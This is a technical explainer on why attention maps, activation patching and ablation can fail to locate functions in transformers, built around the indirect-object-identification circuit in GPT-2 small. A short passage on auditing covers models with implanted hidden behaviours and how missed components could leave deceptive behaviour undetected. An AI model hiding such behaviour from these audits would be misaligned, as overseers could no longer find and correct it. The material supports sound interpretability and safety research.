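# Why attention analysis, patching and ablation can fail to locate functions in transformers

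## Transformers, circuits and what it means to locate a function

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs from its internal parts. Most of it concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models. Much of the work is localization, in which a researcher picks something the model can do, such as working out which of two people received a gift, and looks for the parts of the network that do it. Researchers have three standard methods. They inspect attention weights, which show how much a part of the network draws on each earlier word. They swap internal values between runs on different prompts, which is called patching. Or they ablate a part, which means removing its contribution to see how the answer changes. Each method can miss a part that matters or credit one that doesn't, and many of the reasons lie in how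 transformers are built.

### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It gives every token in that vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would continue the text. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1.

Between the tokens and the logits runs the residual stream, a vector (a long list of numbers) at each token position. It begins as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token and one for its place in the text. Every layer then reads the stream and adds something to it. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which still supplies much of the evidence about these methods, has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads followed by a block of neurons known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron). If $x_i$ is the stream as it enters layer $i$, then

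$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j} + m_i$$

where $h_{i,j}$ is the output of head $j$ and $m_i$ the output of the MLP.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) works out the consequences of this additive form. The stream does no computation itself and only carries information between layers. A head's output stays available to every later layer unless something cancels it, and two components can use different directions of the same vector without interfering with each other. The stream also carries information around any component under study. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes this bypass because it means that an experiment on one head always leaves other routes open.

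Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one token position to another. A head working at position $i$ first multiplies the stream at each position $j$, up to and including $i$, by a matrix $W_V$, which gives a value vector for each position. It then averages the value vectors using its attention weights $A_{ij}$, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Finally it multiplies the average by a second matrix, $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream at position $i$. The three steps collapse into a weighted sum of projected value vectors, the form in which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also presents them:

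$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The formula has two separable parts. The weights $A_{ij}$ come from the QK circuit, which uses one matrix to turn the stream at position $i$ into a query and another to turn the stream at position $j$ into a key. The better the query and key match, the larger the weight. The product $W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the separation with a thought experiment on simplified models with attention layers but no MLPs. They run the model once and record every attention weight, then run it again with the weights frozen at those values. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens, because computing the attention weights was the only nonlinear step.

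The QK circuit is much easier to inspect than the OV circuit, since anyone can plot a head's attention weights as a grid. But these weights don't show what the head transmits. That depends on the OV circuit, which *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes as the opaque half because value vectors are dense and their coordinates need not correspond to anything a person could name.

An earlier head's output can also feed into a later head's queries or keys, which changes where the later head attends, or into its values, which changes what information the later head moves. A head can therefore strongly affect an answer without writing anything that directly affects the logits.

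The MLP works on each position separately. It passes the stream through a layer of neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function, and adds the result back to the stream. The model applies layer normalization before every attention layer, before every MLP, and before the unembedding, the last matrix, which turns the final stream into logits. Layer normalization subtracts the vector's mean, divides by a measure of the vector's spread, and applies a learned linear transformation.

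Without layer normalization, each logit would be an exact sum of contributions from each head, each MLP and the starting vectors, and a researcher could read off each one's contribution. Layer normalization complicates this slightly because it divides by the spread, which depends on every component's output. The nonlinear neurons and the attention weights complicate it much more, because they make later components' outputs depend on earlier ones.

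### What a circuit claim asserts

A transformer's forward pass forms a graph whose nodes are components such as heads and MLPs. An edge runs from one component to another that reads its output from the stream. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim is responsible for a particular behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a practical definition, a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. Most published circuits come with a stronger claim that includes an account of what each part does.

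The evidence for such claims comes from two interventions, ablation and activation patching. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average or another uninformative value, which removes its contribution. Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from a run on a different prompt. Researchers usually measure the effect with the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a competing answer.

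Patching takes three passes through the model. The first runs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and stores all the activations. The second runs a corrupted prompt, which matches the clean one but lacks the information the task needs. The third reruns one of the prompts with a single component's activation replaced by its value from the other, and recomputes everything downstream. If the logit difference changes, the component carried information that differs between the two prompts.

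### The running example: indirect object identification

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), and later work on these methods often re-examines it. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt opens with "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends with "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". Four positions matter: the indirect object "Mary" (IO), the first "John" (S1), the second "John" (S2) and the final word "to" (END), where the model must produce the answer.

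Across 100,000 sentences that Wang and colleagues built from templates, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

A model can solve the task by collecting the names, discarding any that occur twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads in seven classes carry out a procedure close to this one. In the table, each head's label gives its layer before the point and its number within that layer after it, both counted from zero.

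| Class | Heads | Attends from → to | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | word after S1 → S1 | Copies information about the first "John" onto the next word |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 → S1 | Marks that "John" has already occurred, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 → word after S1 | Gives the same signal by a two-step route |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END → S2 | Turns the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
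| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END → IO | Copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END → IO | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END → names, in varying proportions | Contributes little until the Name Movers are gone |

They found the classes by working backward from the logits. Their main tool was path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. It takes a head's activation from a sentence with three unrelated names and feeds it to one chosen receiver, while the other heads in between keep their original outputs. This isolates the head's direct effect on the receiver.

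With the logits as receiver, only a few late heads had a large effect. Three of them lowered the logit difference when patched, which means they had been supporting the right answer. On average these heads gave "Mary" an attention weight of 0.59, and the more they attended to a name, the more they wrote in the direction of that name's logit (a correlation above 0.81). To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the stream at a name token and pushed it through each head's OV matrix, as if the head attended only to that token. The same name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head, so they called these heads Name Movers. Two other heads raised the logit difference when patched. With the sign reversed, they passed the same copying test 98% of the time, and Wang and colleagues called them Negative Name Movers.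 They speculate that these heads help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

Next they asked why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Using path patching into the Name Movers' queries, they found four heads, which they called S-Inhibition heads. Patching all four together increased the Name Movers' attention to the first "John". These heads transmit both the identity of the repeated name and its position, and the researchers separated the two signals by patching in outputs from altered sentences. Inverting the identity signal cut the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Inverting the position signal had a larger effect, reducing it to −0.99, so that the model now favoured "John".

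But the S-Inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so information about its position must reach them another way. Patching into their values pointed to four earlier heads. Two of these, the Duplicate Token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two attend to the word after the first "John", as induction heads do. Induction heads are a known type that continues repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and attending to what followed it. They depend on an earlier head that marks each token with the identity of the one before it, and path patching into the induction heads' keys found two such Previous Token heads. To check the heads outside the task, Wang and colleagues ran the model on random token sequences repeated twice, where the main heads of all three classes showed the expected attention patterns. Three weaker heads (0.10, 5.8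 and 5.9) were included in the circuit because they affect the S-Inhibition heads' keys. Their attention patterns are less distinct, and 0.10 did not show up in the random-token test.

The researchers found the last class by accident. To check that they had not missed any Name Movers, they removed all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the first path-patching experiment on the damaged model, they found other heads that now produced much of the logit difference. They kept the eight strongest that belonged to no other class, a cut-off they call arbitrary, and named them Backup Name Movers. Only four of the eight closely resemble ordinary Name Movers.

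### Necessary, sufficient, and what the part does

"These heads do IOI" can mean at least three things: that the model fails without them, that they are enough to produce the behaviour, or that they perform a particular step, such as copying a name. People frequently confuse these meanings, even though evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, put numbers on the first two. They studied how models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The key to the cabinet". Their measure is the agreement gap $G$, the log probability of the singular verb minus that of the plural one, or the reverse if the base sentence has a plural subject. Write $G^b$ for the gap on the base sentence and $G^s$ for the gap on its twin, "The keys to the cabinet". For a set of components $C$,

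$$\mathrm{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow \mathrm{avg}}}{G^b} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^b - G^s}$$

Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when average values replace the activations of $C$. Sufficiency is how far the model moves towards the twin's answer when $C$ alone receives the twin's activations. In an invented example, the gap is 3 on the base sentence and −3 on the twin. If averaging a head leaves a gap of 0.6, the head is 80% necessary. If swapping in its activation from the twin leaves a gap of 1.5, the head is 25% sufficient, because the gap has moved 1.5 of the 6 units towards the twin's. The model depends heavily on this head, but swapping the head's activation alone doesn't change the verb.

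Redundancy produces the opposite case. If either of two heads can deliver the same signal, each may be sufficient and neither necessary.

What "sufficient" means also depends on the test. Yao and colleagues swap activations inside a model that is otherwise running normally. Circuit studies usually require more: the circuit must still work with everything outside it ablated. Even then, components outside the circuit may contribute more than they seem to. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports sets of around eight components that suffice to predict a given token, but the test restricts the model at only one position. Any heads in the set still read values from the surrounding positions, where the whole network has run as usual.

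A sufficient circuit also need not be the only one. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the same simple copying task, varying only how common the input tokens were. The circuits had different edges, but these were largely interchangeable between conditions. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A search that returns one working subgraph has found one way to do the task, which is not enough evidence to call it "the" circuit.

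For this reason, some researchers now test necessity separately. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, describes a discovery procedure that yields only sufficient circuits. A follow-up test removed the 20 top-ranked connections from the full model. Performance on the study's main measure collapsed in every model, while removing other sets of 20 did no comparable damage. A new search after the circuit was removed found no strong replacement. This search would have exposed any backup heads, so it makes the case for necessity much stronger than the ablation alone would.

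A claim about a component's role is of a different kind, and neither formula tests it. The Name Movers show how far the three kinds of claim can diverge. The evidence that they copy names is about the best in the IOI study, since their attention, their output direction and the copying test all support it. Yet they fail the necessity test even as a group, given that 5% figure. The Negative Name Movers also have a consistent and measurable role, but they are not needed for the right answer. With both removed, the circuit reaches a logit difference of 4.07, higher than the intact model's 3.56.

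A head's familiar label can also mislead about its role in a particular circuit. Induction heads are named for predicting the next word of a repeated sequence, but in the IOI circuit their output serves as a pointer to where "John" appeared earlier. Wang and colleagues did not work out how it does this.

### Missed parts and wrongly credited ones

A false negative is a component or circuit that matters but appears unimportant or absent under the method used. A false positive is one that appears to serve a function it does not serve. Both definitions depend on what "matters" means, so whether a result is an error can depend on which of the three claims is intended.

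Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the Backup Name Movers the canonical false negatives. These heads score low when patched one at a time in the intact model. The low score is roughly right as a measure of which heads produce "Mary" on an ordinary run, but badly wrong as a measure of which heads are able to produce it. A researcher who wants to switch the behaviour off needs to know which heads are able to produce it.

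The evidence on the MLPs in the same model is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues built their circuit from attention heads alone. When they removed the MLPs one at a time, only the first seemed to matter much, but when they removed the other eleven together, the logit difference dropped to −1.1. These results don't settle which of two explanations is right. The single ablations may have produced eleven false negatives. Or removing eleven layers may damage so much general processing that the model would fail at nearly any task, in which case crediting those layers with IOI would be a false positive.

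The two errors have different consequences for someone auditing a model for unwanted functions, such as a hidden tendency to deceive under certain conditions. A false positive wastes time, but further tests can rule out the component it wrongly identified. A false negative gives the auditor no reason to test the component that was missed. An auditor who finds four heads behind an unwanted behaviour and disables them may leave a fifth that takes over, and one who finds none may report that the behaviour isn't there.

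It is an open question whether internal methods can do this. *AuditBench* (2026) collects 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, so the right answer is known and misses can be counted. An automated investigator got some help from tools that look inside the model, but it did best with tools that only prompt the model and read its replies. Those external tools may be becoming less effective, however. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words, which makes it more urgent to inspect their internal activations. Lindsey also reports that the team is shifting its focus away from complete accounts of a model's mechanisms.

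Developers already argue that harmful properties are probably absent from their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment in its models is "very unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, work with adversarially designed training, a review of the training these models received and an alignment assessment. A circuit search that found nothing could add to this evidence only if someone knew how often such searches miss what is there.

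## Attention weights as evidence of information flow

Reading attention weights takes the least computation of the three methods, since one run of the model yields every weight. But a head that attends to *Mary* doesn't necessarily carry information about *Mary* that the answer depends on. The value vector at the attended position may be tiny, or other value vectors may cancel it. The position may hold information that came from elsewhere in the text. Much of the information may travel along the residual stream without passing through any head. Researchers also can't tell from the weights why the head attended there, which is often what they wanted to know.

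*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that forbid a model to use a certain word. At the point of decision, attention to the forbidden word averaged 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it used the word anyway. Attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both cases. Something in the computation differed between the two cases, but the averages were nearly the same. Attention may still have differed, since an average over all heads and layers could hide a difference in one decisive head.

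### The 2019 debate

The best-known argument over attention weights concerned a kind of network older than the transformer. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied models in which a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of those vectors to make a prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the output.

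Jain and Wallace found only weak agreement between attention weights and a ranking of words by how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in each one. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement with a BiLSTM encoder was about 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for one newsgroup task. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, agreement for the film reviews rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM caused the weak agreement, because its vector for one word can contain information from all the others.

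"Attention is not Explanation" also tested whether changing the attention weights, with everything else held fixed, changed the output. Randomly shuffling the weights often left the output almost unchanged, even when one word had received most of the attention. An optimizer then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept a classifier's output within 0.01 of its original value, and it found them for many texts. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. The main exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words are enough to determine the diagnosis.

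Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced these alternative weights. The optimizer had picked a separate set for each text, free of the layers that normally compute them. They ran four tests of their own on the same kind of network:

- They forced the attention weights to be uniform. On a news dataset, the F1 score (a measure of classification quality, at most 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The model hardly needed attention there, so the dataset couldn't show whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes task the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
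- They retrained the model from eight random starting points, to see how much attention weights vary without any adversary. For some data they varied a great deal, which made the alternatives found by the optimizer less remarkable.
- They gave the learned weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905, against 0.863 with uniform weights, so the learned weights did pick out useful words.
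- They trained a whole model to match the original's predictions while moving its attention elsewhere. This worked, but the weights moved less far than in Jain and Wallace's search. When the simple network used these weights, its film-review score dropped to 0.700.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded in "Attention is not not Explanation" that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on what the explanation is for. The weights may offer a plausible account, one that a reader finds sensible, without faithfully describing how the model reached the prediction. Locating a function requires a faithful account. On faithfulness, the paper is closer to Jain and Wallace's "Attention is not Explanation" than the titles suggest, since both found models that reach similar predictions with different weights. Neither paper studied transformers, which can have dozens of successive attention layers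 and a residual stream that carries information around them.

### From weights to contributions

An attention head in a transformer adds up weighted vectors, so a large weight on a short vector may contribute little. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector, $\|A_{ij}\tilde v_j\|$, instead of the weight $A_{ij}$ alone. Here $\tilde v_j = W_O W_V x_j$ is the projected value vector at position $j$.

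Length still leaves out direction, and two long vectors that point opposite ways cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each weighted vector points along the head's total output, $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\tilde v_j$:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\, A_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = A_{ij}\cdot\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\cdot\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

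A position's contribution is the product of its attention weight, the length of its value vector relative to that of the output vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The contributions of all positions sum to 1, but a single one can be negative or larger than 1.

Take a head that attends to three tokens, with values in two dimensions:

| Token | Attention weight | Projected value | Relative norm | Cosine | Contribution |
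|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | (−0.1, 0) | 0.44 | −0.98 | −0.35 |
| Second | 0.15 | (2, 0) | 8.86 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| Third | 0.05 | (0, 1) | 4.43 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The weighted vectors are (−0.08, 0), (0.30, 0) and (0, 0.05), and they add up to (0.22, 0.05). An attention map would show the first token as the main contributor, but nearly all of the output comes from the second, and the first partly cancels it. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure gives 0.08, 0.30 and 0.05, which ranks the second token highest but doesn't show that the first opposes the result.

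Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether their measure finds the tokens a model depends on. They scored each token by its average contribution to later positions, set the projected values of the top or bottom fraction to zero in every layer, and recorded the change in perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well. If a measure is good, zeroing its top tokens should raise perplexity much more than zeroing its bottom tokens. They compared four measures: the raw attention weight, the weight times the value's length, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute size of the contribution weight, relative to the output of the whole layer.

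Contribution weights did best on both counts in four models with seven to eight billion parameters, on mathematics problems and on educational web text. Raw attention weights did worst, and adding direction improved the results more than any other step. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the tokens with the lowest contribution weights also preserved accuracy on question-answering benchmarks at removal rates where selecting tokens by the other measures had begun to reduce it. Excluding the first token of each text, attention weight alone accounts for 45% of the variation in contributions in the same model, while attention weight times cosine accounts for 83%.

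A contribution weight can still mislead, because it measures each token against the head's whole output rather than the part that later components use. In the worked example, the third token scores only 0.05 but supplies all of the output's second coordinate. If a later head uses only that coordinate, only the third token matters, and its low score is a false negative.

### Attention sinks

The first token in the example behaves like an attention sink, a token that draws a large share of attention although it carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 210 studies of attention sinks and reports that in widely used language models such as LLaMA, the first token gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. This token is often just a marker for the beginning of the text. Anyone who read the attention maps literally would wrongly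 conclude that most of the model is processing that marker.

Attention sinks are usually explained by softmax, which forces a head's attention weights to sum to 1. A head with nothing useful to add at some position must still put its weight somewhere. If it puts the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that a head with all its weight on one token can output exactly zero only if that token's value vector is zero, since no other vector can cancel it. OpenAI's gpt-oss model has a built-in substitute for such a token, a learnable sink logit for each head, which *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) counts as another way for a head to abstain.

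Researchers disagree about whether attention sinks do anything beyond absorbing spare attention. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) supports the view that they don't. In two models, the paper zeroed the first token's value only in heads that gave that token more than 75% of their attention on average. Performance should have dropped if the value carried useful content. The paper concludes that the first token mainly absorbs redundant weight in such heads.

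Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that attention sinks actively suppress information. Across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector points slightly against those of other tokens (an average cosine of about −0.2), while the other tokens' value vectors point slightly in the same direction as each other (about +0.2). When a head spreads many small weights over a text, this shared direction accumulates in its output but carries little meaning, and the sink cancels part of it. To test this, they gradually shrank the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30, and perplexity rose steadily. When the vector reached zero, weak head outputs that had pointed elsewhere aligned with the direction that ordinary tokens share, as their account predicts.

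On this account, a head's output is shortest before the sink receives all the attention. In the worked example, if the first token's share of attention increases while the second and third tokens' shares stay in a ratio of three to one, the output shrinks to a length of about 0.015 when the first token has 94% of the attention, then grows back to 0.1 at 100%.

The two results may be compatible, because the interventions cover different heads. One covered only heads that attend almost exclusively to the sink, where little is left to cancel, while the other covered nearly all the layers, including heads that also attend to other tokens. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes sinks with short value vectors, which barely affect the output, from those with long ones, which can dominate it. In Llama-3.1-8B as a whole,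 the first token receives 71% of the attention on average but makes 14% of the contribution.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone excluded attention sinks from their main removal test. When they included sinks, the ranking by attention weight put them at the top, and the models collapsed as soon as they were removed. They count this as an error of the attention ranking, because sinks have no meaning of their own. But the test scores a ranking by how much damage removing its top tokens does, and by that measure the attention ranking was right to put sinks first. Sinks are therefore false positives for the claim that the head copies content from them, but not for the claim that the model depends on their presence.

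### Mixed positions and skip connections

If the value vector is long and points the right way, the head has moved information from the attended position, but that information need not be about the word printed there. For example, the induction heads in the IOI circuit attend from the second "John" to "went", but the information they move from that position is about the first "John". Someone reading the attention map would instead look for a link between "John" and "went".

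Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, measured how common this is in BERT, a transformer in which each token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. They used gradients to estimate how much each head's output depends on the vectors entering its layer, and how much on the original input words. For the vectors entering the layer, the correlation between these estimates and the attention weights was above 0.85 in 90% of heads. For the input words, it was below 0.5 in most heads after only four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four layers. The gradient estimates also suggest that BERT stores general context at the separator token, so the many heads that attend heavily to it are collecting information about the whole text, even though the token looks like a typical sink.

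This problem ended a 2026 study of how language models represent abstraction. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues had planned to use attention maps, for instance to look for heads that connect "Labradoodle" with "dog". They first checked the assumption that a position in a deep layer still represents its original token, and found that by the middle layers the vectors had lost much of their similarity to the original token embeddings. The maps also still looked linguistically structured when they shuffled the embeddings, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions.

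The second finding is more damaging because if a map looks just as meaningful after the words have been shuffled, its appearance is no evidence that the head tracks a relation between them. The loss of similarity is weaker evidence, because a vector can move away from its starting point and still encode the original word in other directions. Pascual and colleagues cite earlier work showing that hidden vectors can often be matched to their input words despite heavy mixing. Abdelhalim and colleagues judged the structure of the maps by eye and give no figures for it, so their result is a reason to run controls with shuffled words, but it doesn't measure how often attention maps are misleading.

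Attention maps also leave out information that stays at its own position and moves up the residual stream through the skip connections. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, used gradients to compare whole paths through the network and found that a significant portion of the information flows through these connections rather than the attention heads. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) summarizes their account as attention putting words into context and skip connections carrying the result to later layers. If a head in layer 3 has already copied a name to the final position, no later head needs to attend to that name again, so someone who examines only the late layers could wrongly conclude that the model has stopped using it.

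### Tracing routes back from the answer

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, replace the single map with a graph of the whole network. Their method starts from the final vector, the one that produces the prediction, and works downward. Each vector $y$ in the graph is a sum of incoming vectors $z_1, \dots, z_m$: the outputs of heads, split by the position they came from, the output of an MLP, and the part that the skip connection carried over. Each incoming vector gets a score for how close it is to the sum:

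$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}, \qquad p_j = \max\big(\|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1,\ 0\big)$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. The method keeps connections above a chosen threshold, moves to the vectors at their lower ends, and repeats.

Ferrando and Voita's method accounts for vector lengths, follows mixed information back through earlier layers, and treats the skip connection as a route like any other. It requires only one run of the model. Ferrando and Voita report that it took 5 seconds on 50 IOI prompts, against 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated search based on patching. The routes contained mostly the IOI heads that Wang and colleagues had found, along with several heads that were active on nearly every prompt. The extra heads disappeared when they subtracted the routes for sentences with three different names, so these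 heads contribute to the prediction but not to IOI in particular.

The formula misses suppression because it assigns zero importance to any vector that points away from the sum. In the worked example, it gives the three weighted vectors importances of 0, 0.74 and 0.26, even though the first token shortens the output considerably. The method also takes the attention weights as given. An S-Inhibition head can enter the routes if its output makes up enough of the residual stream at the final position, but the score doesn't measure its effect on the Name Movers' attention.

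### Why a head attends where it does

Two recent methods trace the attention itself. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, present one called ACC++, which asks what would have to be missing for a head to stop attending to a given token. It works as follows:

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens, for example a Name Mover attending from "to" to "Mary".
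2. Split the stream at "to" into the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Decompose the head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query side and one for the key side (a singular value decomposition). Each earlier component's output along each direction is a candidate signal.
4. Estimate how much each signal adds to the attention weight, then remove the signals from the calculation, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the cause that ACC++ reports.

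ACC++ applies the same procedure on the key side. It starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit, then moves to the heads that sent the signals and repeats the process. This produces a separate circuit for each prompt, using one run of the model and no corrupted prompt. The fourth step recomputes the softmax, so it accounts for competition between tokens. A predecessor that used a linear approximation returned much larger graphs, with an average of 639 connections for IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 154 for ACC++.

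Franco and colleagues used the method on head 9.9, one of the Name Movers. This head attends from the last word to the right name whether the sentence begins "Mary and John" or "John and Mary", so its attention map looks the same, but the incoming signals differ. When the right name comes second, head 9.9 attends to it because four other heads mark it with a signal that an automated labelling procedure described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name comes first, this signal doesn't help, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The same attention pattern in one head can therefore belong to two different mechanisms.

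Another language model wrote and graded the labels, so they may be unreliable. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, and 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B, passed a test for being interpretable at all. ACC++ can show that an MLP sent the decisive signal, but not what caused the MLP to send it. The threshold in the fourth step is based on a rule of thumb.

The other method, from Anthropic, extends attribution graphs, which describe a computation as connections between learned features (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). Earlier graphs froze the attention weights, so they could show only that information had moved from one word to another. The extended graphs also show which head moved it and why that head attended there.

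*QK attributions* address the reason for the attention. Before softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions is the product $q^\top W_{QK}\,k$, where $q$ and $k$ are the streams at the attending and attended positions. If each stream is a sum of features plus a bias and an unexplained remainder, the product expands into a sum over pairs:

$$q^\top W_{QK}\,k = \sum_{a,b} q_a^\top W_{QK}\,k_b$$

Each term shows how much one feature at the attending position, together with one at the attended position, raises or lowers the score. *Head loadings* address which head did the moving. For a connection from a source feature with activation $a_s$ and direction $v_s$ to a target feature with activation $a_t$ and direction $v_t$, the loading of head $h$ is

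$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\big)\, A^h_{ts}$$

where $A^h_{ts}$ is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's. To keep these terms separate, the researchers extract features at every layer, so that no connection passes through a chain of several heads.

Kamath and colleagues studied the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The earlier graph showed a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the answer, which means only that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". The head loadings attributed that connection to a small set of heads. The QK attributions showed that these heads attended to "Sally" because they favour names in general, and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the "name of aunt or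 uncle" features only where these heads compute their attention, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads to get this effect, probably in part because other heads compensated.

In a second case, the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Here too, the earlier graph only connected the letter B with the answer B. The new analysis found heads that tend to attend to any token carrying a "correct answer" feature, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers weakened that feature on option B and added it to option A or C, and report that these interventions confirmed the mechanism. They could not work out how the model recognizes 1945 as correct, because the graph's error nodes, which represent what the features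 don't capture, hid the inputs from other words.

A more basic limit is that the method explains a score before softmax, while the attention weight also depends on the scores of all other positions. A head may attend to one token mainly because something lowered the scores of the rest. The data contain the relevant terms, but so far researchers have to search for them by hand. Kamath and colleagues also left out the effect of word order, which should matter if a text mentions several aunts.

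### What attention maps are still good for

An attention map gives the exact proportions in which a single head mixes the vectors it receives. The close agreement that Pascual and colleagues found for those vectors supports this. Maps therefore make it easy to find candidates, such as heads that always attend to the previous token, for other methods to test, as Wang and colleagues did with the Name Movers.

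Attention maps can also rule out direct information flow from a position if the weights are small enough. A position adds at most its attention weight times the length of its projected value vector to a head's output. The length matters, as the 0.15 in the worked example shows, and many small weights can add up. Sliding-window layers limit attention to nearby tokens and set all other weights to exactly zero, so their heads receive nothing directly from tokens outside the window. To show that no information left a position at all, a researcher would have to rule out direct flow from it in every head of every layer, because a single intermediate token could pass the information on. Even that is enough only where attention is the sole route between positions. *Sightline* (2026) points to hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with state-space layers. These layers also carry information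 from one token to another, but attention maps don't show it.

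## Activation patching and interactions between components

An attention map can suggest that a head matters, and activation patching can test whether it does. But the result of patching also depends on the activity of other components, which causes many of its false negatives.

### Noising and denoising

A patching experiment starts with two prompts that differ in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Both prompts are in English and about where a landmark is, so copying an activation between them changes only information about the landmark. A component that detects the language of the text should have about the same activation in both runs, so patching it should have almost no effect.

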